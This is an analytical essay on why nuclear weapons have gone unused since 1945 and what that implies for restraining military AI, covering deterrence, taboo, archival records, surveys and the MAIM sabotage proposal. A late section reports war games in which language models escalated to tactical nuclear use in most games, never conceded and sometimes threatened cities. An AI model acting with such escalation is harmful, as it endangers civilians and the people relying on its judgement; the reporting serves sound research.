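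States had reason to spend so much on nuclear weapons because a weapon can be valuable as a threat even if it is a poor choice in battle. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that nuclear weapons give their owners a "decisive battlefield advantage", but in 2023 they called the weapons "uniquely politically effective". The later wording fits the record better. Britain's nuclear weapons did not help it recover the Falklands, but they may well have affected how the Soviet Union treated Britain.

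On this account, future restraint depends on whether engineers make nuclear weapons more useful. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he had never faced, or been able to imagine, a situation in which he would have recommended striking first with nuclear weapons, but he had large strategic weapons in mind. General James Cartwright, who had commanded American nuclear forces, considered in an interview that year whether precision would make the weapons more usable, and answered, "It could be." Jeffrey Lewis and Scott Sagan argue that the United States should aim nuclear weapons only at targets that it cannot reliably destroy by other means. That would be a tighter rule than the United States has had, but on the military-fit account, leaders would use a nuclear weapon once such a target mattered enough.

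The account also has trouble with cases where a weapon offers some advantage without being essential, since leaders have other reasons to forgo a modest advantage. Tannenwald also replies that American forces had good conventional alternatives partly because of the stigma against nuclear weapons, which is a problem for the account since a weapon's usefulness depends on what else an army has developed.

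### Reputation and precedent

In *Taboo or tradition?*, T. V. Paul (2010) argues that the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that a state that launched one would lose standing with others. Leaders who expect this loss hold back even without any threat from an enemy, which Paul calls *self-deterrence*. A series of such decisions builds a tradition that makes the next leader more reluctant. In Paul's view, this tradition partly explains the absence of nuclear attacks on states without nuclear weapons.

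Paul admires Tannenwald's case studies but thinks "taboo" is the wrong word for what they describe. A real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, but nuclear states write strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and their leaders have considered it in many crises. Sagan also prefers the word "tradition". Goddard and Larkin credit Eden's *The contingent taboo* (2010) with showing that American officials argued throughout the Korean and Vietnam wars about whether they could and should use nuclear weapons. Eden found that such arguments had not entirely disappeared by the 1991 Gulf War.

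Some scholars answer that a taboo can have exceptions. Most people regard killing as taboo but accept it in self-defence, so a state might sincerely believe in the nuclear taboo and still make an exception for its own survival. Harald Müller disagrees, because he thinks a taboo allows no exceptions. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "taboo", but it also concerns what happens when the stakes rise, and there Paul's view is more worrying. He thinks leaders can alter the tradition if circumstances press them. In 2010 he noted that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons to include prevention and pre-emption against "rogue states" and terrorists.

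Worrying about precedent differs slightly from worrying about reputation, because the concern is whether others will later use nuclear weapons on the country's allies or troops, rather than what they will think of the country. The United States has a selfish reason to preserve the tradition of non-use, since its very strong conventional forces give it a lot to lose if nuclear use becomes normal. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found in a survey that fear of setting a precedent was the main reason Americans gave for opposing nuclear use.

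Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?*, ask whether the norm would survive if it rested on strategic rather than moral reasons. They compare it with the norm against bombing cities, which collapsed in the Second World War, and conclude that nuclear non-use is much more fragile than most analysts think.

### Where the predictions differ

Most wars cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because several of them predict restraint at once. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, would predict in four situations, with the moral taboo included for comparison.

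| Situation | Fear of retaliation | Poor military fit | Reputation and precedent | Moral taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has no bomb and no nuclear ally, and conventional weapons would work as well | Nothing prevents use | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| The opponent can retaliate, and only a nuclear weapon would destroy the target | Restraint | Use | Probably restraint | Restraint |
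| The opponent has no bomb and no nuclear ally, and only a nuclear weapon would destroy the target | Use | Use | Restraint unless the stakes are very high | Restraint |
| As in the row above, but another state has recently used a nuclear weapon and gained from it | Use | Use | Use becomes much more likely | Restraint, if the moral belief survives |

Paul and Tannenwald differ most clearly in the last row. Leaders who hold back to protect an unbroken record have much less to protect once somebody has broken it, while leaders who think nuclear use is wrong still have that reason to hold back. The response to a breach would therefore matter a great deal. A nuclear reprisal might restore fear of retaliation, but it would also confirm that nuclear weapons are a normal instrument of policy, contrary to the taboo.

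### What retaliation against AI would look like

If fear of retaliation kept nuclear weapons unused, the first question for AI is whether an attack would bring equally frightening retaliation. The closest parallel is retaliation in kind, where a state that launched AI-run cyberattacks could expect to suffer them too. This would restrain some governments more than others, since a dictatorship that controls its own media has less to fear from AI-written propaganda than a democracy does. Victims could also respond with sanctions or military force, but for most uses of AI they would threaten far less damage than a nuclear war. In the earlier calculation, *C* would be small, so *p* would have to be large. To deter the attack, the victim would need to convince the attacker that retaliation was nearly certain.

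Certainty depends on attribution, and with AI a victim may have to establish both who attacked and whether they used the forbidden kind of AI. Investigators might trace a drone to a particular army from its wreckage and still not know whether a person or a program chose the target. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and that a state can change the software after inspectors have left. Some attackers, such as criminal groups, also have no territory or population to threaten.

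The threat of retaliation in kind also deters only if both sides are currently holding back. Armies kept gas off most battlefields of the Second World War because each side stood to lose the other's restraint by using it first. A government that believes its rival already uses AI to pick targets has no such restraint to lose. An AI system that misidentified a target could also end restraint by mistake, as the lost German bombers did in 1940, before either government had decided to end it.

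Some writers want to aim the threat at AI projects instead of AI use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, then move on to physical attacks on power plants or data centres. The three argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because each is vulnerable to sabotage and has reason to fear a rival's success. They want governments to make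 it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what they are doing.

The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that rivals may not be able to tell when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a state with submarines at sea can reply afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must judge from outside how close a secret project is to superintelligence, which nobody has built or knows how to recognise in advance. If it waits for good evidence, it may be too late, but if it acts on poor evidence, it may start a war over an ordinary research project. The project's owner also has a strong reason to hide progress or to hurry.

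Supporters can answer that large AI projects are at least partly visible. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and Lamberth and Scharre regard such hardware as one of the few parts of AI that outsiders can observe or control. But they also report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of image-recognition performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that pattern holds for more general systems, a project to train an equally capable model becomes easier to hide each year. After training, thieves or the developers can also copy the model elsewhere, and then bombing the data centre would not remove it.

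Credibility is also a problem. Losing a data centre would be expensive but bearable, while attacking one in a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war. A government could reasonably doubt that its rival would take that risk based on a guess about a computer program. The threat is more believable if the rival thinks a superintelligent opponent would be as dangerous as a nuclear attack, so how well MAIM works depends on what governments believe about superintelligence.

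### A technology in daily use

If limited usefulness explains the non-use of nuclear weapons, restraint looks harder to achieve with AI, which is good at routine military jobs such as planning maintenance and sorting photographs. Scharre and Lamberth compared AI in 2022 to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and wrote that a promise of "no AI" in war would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They expected a ban on all military AI to be infeasible, but saw some hope for limits on particular uses. By 2023 they could point to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as a further difficulty, because the same system that writes business letters may also help someone plan a cyberattack.

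Restraint based on poor performance is also temporary if performance is improving. A commander who refuses an autonomous weapon because it makes too many mistakes has no reason to refuse a later version that makes fewer.

Scharre and Lamberth propose a framework for finding the exceptions. It draws on work by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important influence on whether states will give it up. Scharre and Lamberth ask two questions about any proposed limit. The first is whether states want it (*desirability*). States weigh the weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, a broad term that covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting the political order or setting off a crisis. The second is whether the limit could work (*feasibility*). That depends on whether the rule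 is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to agree.

The horror of a weapon is not enough to make states give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to military value. Chemical weapons have some military use, since even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers wear masks in which they see, breathe and aim badly. But for most states that advantage is too small to outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation in kind. Nuclear powers keep their weapons because they provide military value that a state cannot get any other way.

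A ban on chemical weapons is also feasible, because any soldier can understand "no gas" and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances fared worse. Before the First World War, states tried to limit submarines by requiring them to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply, but its submarines became easy targets for lightly armed merchant ships. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules, but they bound only two governments and limited what those governments built and deployed in peacetime, when there was less pressure to cheat than in war.

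Swarms of small drones that hunt people without further human decisions are a good test case for AI. They have high military value because they are cheap and could attack in numbers that no human crew could control. Campaigners also consider them horrible, fearing that they would kill civilians or spread to terrorists. Manufacturers would probably reply that good software hits fewer bystanders than artillery does. At best for the campaigners, states would be divided on whether restraint is desirable.

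Feasibility makes the case worse. A ban on swarms that choose their own targets would be fairly clear on paper, but inspectors couldn't check it by looking at a drone, because the forbidden part is software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest instead banning all small armed drones, whether or not they choose their own targets, since inspectors can see whether a drone carries a weapon. But this wider ban would require armies to give up much more. That was already a lot to ask in 2022, and small armed drones have since become an everyday weapon for both sides in the war in Ukraine. Many states and armed groups would also have to agree, since the parts are cheap and sold for civilian use. The framework therefore predicts that a ban on swarms will probably fail unless something lowers the drones' value, such as a cheap defence, or makes them seem much more horrible than they do now.

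This explanation offers more hope for restraint in AI where a use has little military value, the rule is simple and few parties are involved. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons meets the last two conditions fairly well, since "a human decides" is easy to understand and only nine states have such weapons. But compliance would be hard to verify, because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, an adversary probably could not observe what role AI plays in another state's nuclear command system.

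If Paul is right that a record of non-use restrains leaders, states may find it easier to avoid delegating nuclear launch to AI, because they still have an unbroken record to protect. A government might refuse to delegate partly to avoid giving its rivals an excuse to do the same. States have no comparable record to protect where a practice is already common, as with AI that helps an army choose targets.

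### Restraint that hardens into a norm

Defenders of the stigma explanation can accept most of these points. Tannenwald holds that norms change the probability of an action without determining it, and she objects only to explanations that leave norms out. Deterrence theorists say that leaders avoid "unacceptable" costs, but their theory does not explain what makes a cost unacceptable. The number of weapons does not explain this either, since the United States and Israel had roughly 20,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1991 and failed to deter Iraq. Reputation also depends on norms, because using nuclear weapons damages a state's reputation only if others disapprove. Paul's account starts from the physical effects of the bomb, but it also depends on people being horrified by those effects.

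Scharre and Lamberth allow for the same point. They write of *perceived* horribleness and admit that states do not always judge it logically. They find it hard to say why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, but states have banned lasers designed to blind. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot-control gas on civilians but bars soldiers from using it on enemy troops. Old prohibitions on poison probably helped the modern ban on gas. If past norms affect how horrible a weapon seems, military value and stigma are not fully separate explanations.

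Self-interest and stigma may also matter at different times. Leaders might first avoid a weapon because it is dangerous or inconvenient, and their successors might inherit the habit along with the idea that decent states do not use such weapons. Tannenwald describes such a change in American thinking, in which battlefield uses that some officials once found plausible became "practically unthinkable". Scharre and Lamberth expect that a weapon can acquire a stigma over time if it causes needless suffering or gives no decisive advantage. On this view, the limited usefulness of nuclear weapons kept the temptation to use them low and gave the taboo time to grow, rather than making it unnecessary.

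For AI, this suggests starting with restraint that requires states to give up little. Lamberth and Scharre recommend that states get used to cooperating by starting with measures that hardly anyone opposes, such as an agreement on how uncrewed ships should behave near one another, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. They also think a weapon is easier to ban before armies rely on it. A small success can lead to a larger one, as the 1997 ban on landmines probably helped make the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible.

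However, norms can weaken as well as strengthen. Goddard and Larkin stress that people argue about what norms mean and use one norm to weaken another. In their example, states had a norm against assassination, but once drones and precision weapons let them kill individuals at little risk, supporters described these targeted killings as self-defence that spared civilians. Supporters of small nuclear weapons could make the same argument, and it is even easier to make for AI. A government that wants autonomous weapons can accept the norm that protects civilians and claim that its software follows it better than frightened soldiers do.

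## What archives, surveys and war games show about nuclear restraint

The most direct evidence on why nuclear weapons went unused comes from American archives, which hold minutes of officials' private debates about using them. Tannenwald used these records to compare the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. In all three wars, officials gave several kinds of reasons, so scholars who attribute restraint to a taboo and those who attribute it to interests can often quote the same documents.

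### Korea

President Truman and his advisers discussed atomic weapons on and off during the first year of the Korean War, which began in June 1950. At the end of November Chinese troops entered in force, and the American-led side faced possible defeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top military officers, gave military reasons for holding back. The United States had too few bombs to use them in Asia when it might need them in Europe, and the chiefs saw few useful targets in Korea. They also worried that if an atomic strike failed to decide the battle, enemies elsewhere would fear the bomb less.

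In November 1950 a State Department official warned that even if atomic bombs achieved no more than conventional ones, the world would react very differently, because people saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month Truman gave the impression at a press conference that the United States was actively considering using it. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington, and officials from developing countries suggested that the United States was willing to use such methods on Asians but not on Europeans. When the Joint Chiefs advised against atomic weapons at the end of November, they cited world opinion as well as battlefield conditions and the risk of escalation.

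Interests alone can explain nearly all of this. Bombs were scarce, targets were doubtful, and the United States needed its allies, so their horror at the bomb was one more practical reason not to use it. Tannenwald replies that this reason existed only because people had already put the bomb in a special category. She also doubts that the military objections were independent of what officers felt about the bomb, since whether people found good targets tended to match whether they wanted to use it. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General Douglas MacArthur that Korea offered many large targets but that American forces were badly prepared for nuclear combat. Tannenwald thinks Truman's dislike of the weapon had slowed their preparation. This is plausible, but preparation might well have been just as slow because the weapon was new and scarce.

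Several of the strongest moral statements about nuclear restraint in Korea are later recollections. Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, recalled that Americans would have "worn the mark of Cain" if they had destroyed Chinese cities, and that Truman never spent an instant thinking about all-out war with China. But in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway received authority to answer a major Chinese air attack launched from outside Korea with an atomic strike. Minutes from the time deserve more weight than later memories, because people who look back after nuclear use has become shameful have a reason to remember their own restraint as moral.

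The minutes from 1953 are especially useful because Eisenhower wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons. Tactical nuclear weapons were available when he took office in January, and the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. The National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons seven times that spring. Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target and called nuclear weapons "simply another weapon in our arsenal". On 31 March he agreed with Dulles that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using them. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", and he complained about spending vast sums on weapons the country could not use. The government kept part of that sentence secret until December 1996.

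In May the council approved a plan to launch a major attack on China if the truce talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan would have taken effect the following year, but within weeks China accepted terms and the two sides signed a truce.

The taboo's explanatory power is limited, because Eisenhower and Dulles resented it and still approved a nuclear attack on paper. Tannenwald concedes that the Korean War ended partly because China chose to settle, and she claims only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to nuclear weapons and bought time. A purely military explanation also fits the records poorly. Bombs were no longer scarce, the president thought them cheaper than conventional ones for the same effect, and he and Dulles worried far more about public opinion than about Soviet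 retaliation. They were talking to their own advisers, so they weren't posturing for an enemy.

### Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by a small country without using a nuclear weapon. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that low-yield weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation by the Soviet Union or China had very little to do with the decision not to use them.

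Documents from the time give escalation more weight. In a February 1965 memo, George Ball, the undersecretary of state, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would create "probably irresistible pressures for a major Soviet involvement". He added that the United States would be accused of using nuclear weapons only against nonwhite people. Ball did not say whether the strategic or the moral reason mattered more. The Joint Chiefs thought the risk of a wider war was lower. In March 1964 they argued that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive.

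The best evidence for a taboo in these years is that officials did not even want to discuss the option. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the military, tried to interest State Department planners in some hypothetical weapons. A nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In one version the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners still opposed every version. If they had objected only to fallout or to civilian deaths, these designs should have interested at least a few of them.

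A supporter of the interest explanation could answer that the planners wanted to keep a simple line that the Soviet Union would recognise. The story also comes from Cohen's memoir, and he had reason to portray his opponents as irrational. But other records support the same conclusion. In September 1967 an official listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. He marked the last, using small nuclear weapons to turn part of North Vietnam into wasteland, "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968, during the siege of American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland convened a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours still caused a public outcry.

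President Nixon's case helps test whether a taboo restrains someone who does not share it. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan to bomb North Vietnam massively, mine its harbours and invade by land. It also called for destroying the main passes on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route, possibly with nuclear weapons. A separate and even more secret study examined nuclear strikes on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge protests that October, and in his memoirs he suggested that the worldwide furor had undermined it. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because Nixon might lose the 1972 election as a result.

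The stigma reading is that Nixon held back because other people thought nuclear use was wrong, and the interest reading is that he wanted to win an election. These are compatible, since voters' disgust can lose a politician votes. It is harder to say how much of the disgust concerned nuclear weapons. The protesters opposed the war as a whole, and most of Duck Hook was conventional, so Nixon might also have cancelled a fully conventional plan.

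### The Gulf War

In 1990 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest conventional army, and American planners feared heavy casualties. In the desert, small nuclear weapons could have hit massed troops or buried bunkers far from any city. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Military planners studied a few nuclear options, but political leaders never seriously discussed them. At Camp David in December 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones.

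The United States did not need nuclear weapons to win the Gulf War, so Tannenwald puts more weight on how officials talked about them. In 1953 the president and his secretary of state wanted to destroy the taboo. In 1991 senior officials defended it, and the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary in October 1990 that "we're not going to let that genie loose". However, Powell's remark is consistent with worry about precedent as well as moral objection, because it concerns what would follow if nuclear weapons were used.

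This change in how officials talked is good evidence that a norm had developed, but weaker evidence that the norm was strong, because the officials gave up little by respecting it. The Gulf War also shows how poorly threats indicate intentions. In January 1991 the United States hinted to Iraq that it might use nuclear weapons, although American leaders had already privately ruled this out. Secretary of State James Baker called the policy "calculated ambiguity".

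The strongest archival evidence for the stigma explanation comes from the records of Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon, who had no wish to make the taboo look stronger than it was. The archives provide much less evidence about other countries. Tannenwald suggests that Israel or Pakistan might respect the taboo mainly as a concession to people who believe in it.

### Survey experiments

Leaders feared that the public would condemn them for using nuclear weapons, so researchers have asked whether it would. In a survey experiment, Press and colleagues gave groups of Americans different versions of a story about nuclear and conventional strikes, varying how likely each strike was to succeed. Aversion to nuclear use was weak and depended largely on how well the weapons would work. More people preferred the nuclear strike as its advantage grew. Most of those who still chose the conventional strike were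 worried about setting a precedent, not morally opposed.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a harder choice. They thought older polls were misleading about American attitudes because none had put respondents in the situation of 1945, when the alternative to the bomb seemed to be a bloody invasion. In July 2015, they surveyed a representative sample of Americans using an invented news story. In the story, as Stanford News (2017) describes it, Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf, Congress declared war, and the president could either send troops to march on Tehran or use a nuclear weapon.

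In the survey's scenario, a ground attack would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports that 60 per cent of Sagan's respondents supported a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent still approved when it would kill two million. Sagan found it politically significant that support hardly fell when the death toll rose twentyfold.

One possible explanation from psychology is *psychic numbing*, the tendency to feel less for each additional victim as the numbers grow. If so, respondents may have noticed the American soldiers, whom they could imagine, and treated both civilian figures as simply "a lot". Their approval would then be less considered, but it could be just as dangerous in a real crisis.

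Sagan concluded that the public would be unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime. This counts against the idea that ordinary Americans regard nuclear use as forbidden in all circumstances. Eisenhower and Nixon expected an uproar that these surveys suggest might not come.

Leaders held back partly because they worried about opinion abroad as well as at home. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American policy document on nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Its drafters expected Americans to rally behind the war, but they also expected many to doubt that it was just. They expected this doubt to be more common in other countries, especially in Western Europe. Attlee's journey to Washington in 1950 fits that forecast. Majority support at home does not help much if allies close their bases or a large minority protests.

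In 2022, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino put similar questions to people in Britain, France and Israel, and found little sign of an absolute taboo there either. Their results don't show how these publics would react to nuclear use by another country's government, which is the reaction American leaders usually had to worry about.

Other scholars object to the method. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that the survey scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. They ran their own experiment just before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons so that party loyalty could affect the answers as it would in life. Goddard and Larkin call the survey evidence impressive but contested, and think its theoretical problems make it a poor guide to the past and future of non-use. A respondent's answer also does not show which of the rival motives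 produced it.

There are also more basic reasons why these surveys may not show what leaders would do. The survey scenario tells respondents how many people will die under each option, whereas Truman's advisers could not agree on whether Korea had suitable targets. Respondents do not have to give the order or live with having given it, and no allies, generals or political opponents try to change their minds. It is also easier to approve of a decision a president has already made than to urge him to make it.

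Elites may think differently from voters about using nuclear weapons. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a reply on Lawyers, Guns & Money to a draft of the first survey, pointed out that almost nobody in either American party had seriously proposed using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran. Fifty years earlier, some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option. If leaders have absorbed the norm more deeply than voters have, surveys of voters underestimate its strength. The opposite is also possible, because a future president may take office without having absorbed it.

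### War games with officials and with language models

War games put people with relevant experience in a simulated crisis. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied the records of games played by American policymakers and officers and found them reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. This supports the idea of a gap between elites and the public, and fear of nuclear retaliation alone would not explain their reluctance. But players know that nobody will die, and their choices don't show whether they held back because the weapons seemed useless, because they feared the consequences or because they thought it wrong. The reasons they give may be the ones they think their colleagues expect.

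In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran war games with language models in place of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the early Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it actually did. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Both sides chose their moves simultaneously.

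At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. At least one side threatened strategic strikes, meaning large attacks on the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent of the games. The table gives each model's rates as a share of the games it played, counting a game twice when the model played itself.

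| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was, because both times it reached full nuclear war, an accident had turned a less extreme choice into that outcome. To imitate miscommunication or technical failure, Payne's rules gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming something more extreme. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minimal one to surrender. When one side took nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

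In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Even then, it described its strikes as limited to military targets and avoided population centres, which Payne reads as a sign of some norm against unrestricted nuclear war. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to launch at an opponent's cities.

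Payne suggests that the human taboo may rest partly on emotion, such as Kennedy and Khrushchev's fear in 1962 or the horror people feel at pictures of Hiroshima. Models discuss nuclear war abstractly, so they might not fully inherit such a taboo. He also suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War strategic writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or that the human taboo may be weaker than people think because it has not yet faced enough pressure.

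The game's rules offer a simpler explanation for much of the nuclear use. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, leaders were told that the opportunity might not come again. The rules did not include voters who protest or allies who close their bases. Tannenwald thinks the taboo influenced American leaders through domestic opinion, world opinion and personal conviction, and of those only something like conviction could have restrained the models. On most readings of the minutes, Eisenhower lacked that conviction, so he might also have used nuclear weapons in a game with these rules.

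This also weakens the argument from emotion. Nixon does not seem to have felt the taboo himself, but it restrained him because other people did. A model with no feelings about Hiroshima might be restrained in the same way if it had to weigh the reaction of allies and voters. A government that relied on such a model would still lose whatever protection it gets from its leaders' own revulsion. Rusk and Robert McNamara, for example, privately rejected first use in the 1960s.

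A simulation like this can show how particular models behave under particular rules, and comparisons within it are more informative than the overall rate. The same model behaved very differently with and without a deadline, so a model's behavior in one setting may not predict its behavior in another. This comparison is imperfect because Payne built the deadlines into different scenarios and did not vary them separately. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

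The tournament cannot show that machines are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because no people played it. Payne cites a closer comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the framing of the scenario affected them strongly. Neither study provides much evidence about why human leaders held back after 1945, since models trained on human writing do not represent the leaders who made those decisions.

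### Near misses and luck

All of this evidence concerns deliberate decisions, but a nuclear war could also have started by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

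Neither the taboo nor deterrence gives much protection against false alarms. The taboo forbids first use, but a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air thinks he is retaliating. Deterrence comes too late if an attack seems to have begun. Restraint then depends on the judgement of whoever is on duty and the quality of the equipment. Better procedures can help, so the outcome is not entirely a matter of luck. But theories about why presidents chose not to use nuclear weapons do not explain why Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile warning on his screen in 1983.

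The 81 years without nuclear use in war, from August 1945 to August 2026, are strong evidence against a high constant risk, but they cannot distinguish a world where nuclear use had become nearly impossible from one that ran a 1 per cent risk every year and was lucky. If the chance of nuclear use was *p* every year, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. That is about 44 per cent if *p* was 1 per cent, about 19 per cent if *p* was 2 per cent, and less than 2 per cent if *p* was 5 per cent. The calculation is a simplification, because the real risk certainly varied from year to year.

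Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for evidence about full nuclear war than for evidence about limited nuclear use. A full war that destroyed most of the world's universities would have left few historians to study it, so the survival of historians is poor evidence that such a war was unlikely. But plenty of historians would have survived the use of a single tactical weapon in Korea or Vietnam. The absence of limited use is therefore real evidence that it was unlikely, and most arguments about the taboo concern limited use.

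### The norm since 2022

In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin then made nuclear threats. In November 2024 Russia revised its published nuclear doctrine to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Russia has reversed the long trend towards vaguer and subtler threats that Tannenwald described, which ran up to the American hints of 1991.

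Threats put a different kind of pressure on the norm than use does. They work partly because people find the prospect of nuclear use shocking, so Putin has been exploiting the stigma as well as weakening it. Other governments have defended the norm. In November 2022 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called for opposition to the use or threat of nuclear weapons, although China was Russia's most important partner. Russia suffered serious setbacks in Ukraine that year but did not use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine, which has none. The taboo would predict this, but Russia also had reason to fear a Western military response and to doubt that a nuclear strike would win the war. The Russian records that could help separate these reasons are not available.

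Eighty-one years of non-use do not show that the norm will last. *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?* uses the norm against bombing cities as a precedent, and that norm gave way within a few years. Governments protested when Japan bombed Chinese cities in 1937, but by 1945 American bombers were burning Japanese cities. The survey results suggest a similar weakness in the nuclear norm. Many people who reject nuclear weapons in general approve of using them when the alternative is losing large numbers of their own soldiers.

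### Which explanation fits best

The evidence as a whole favours a mixed explanation. In the wars the United States fought, nuclear weapons usually offered a modest or uncertain advantage, so leaders had limited temptation to use them. A stigma also made using them politically damaging, and even leaders who disliked the stigma took that into account. This is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a prohibition that everybody feels. Some officials felt such a prohibition, notably in the 1960s, but the surveys suggest that much of the public does not see it as unconditional.

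The evidence that stigma influenced American leaders is fairly strong, because minutes from 1953 record complaints about it. The evidence for how much it mattered is weaker, since no American president after 1945 both badly needed to use a nuclear weapon and clearly had no reason besides stigma to refrain. Eisenhower came closest, but the Korean War ended before he had to choose. For the Soviet Union, China and the other nuclear states, the evidence that stigma mattered is mostly inference from their actions.

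The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise of the argument for stigmatising AI. A stigma can help to restrain a powerful state that already has other reasons to hold back, even when its leaders do not share the stigma. There is little evidence that stigma alone would stop a government that saw a decisive advantage in going ahead.

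## Whether a norm needs a visible catastrophe first

The stigma against nuclear weapons started after American bombs had destroyed two cities. Some writers hope to stigmatise certain kinds of AI before a disaster, but sceptics think people forbid a horror only after they have seen it. Who is right depends on how much of the nuclear taboo came from Hiroshima itself and how much from what people did afterwards.

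### Why AI may have no Hiroshima

The bombing of Hiroshima was a specific event, recorded in photographs and described by survivors. People didn't need a theory to fear the bomb, and the cause of the deaths was clear. Most of the AI harms that worry specialists are forecasts, so campaigners have no photographs or survivors' accounts of them to show.

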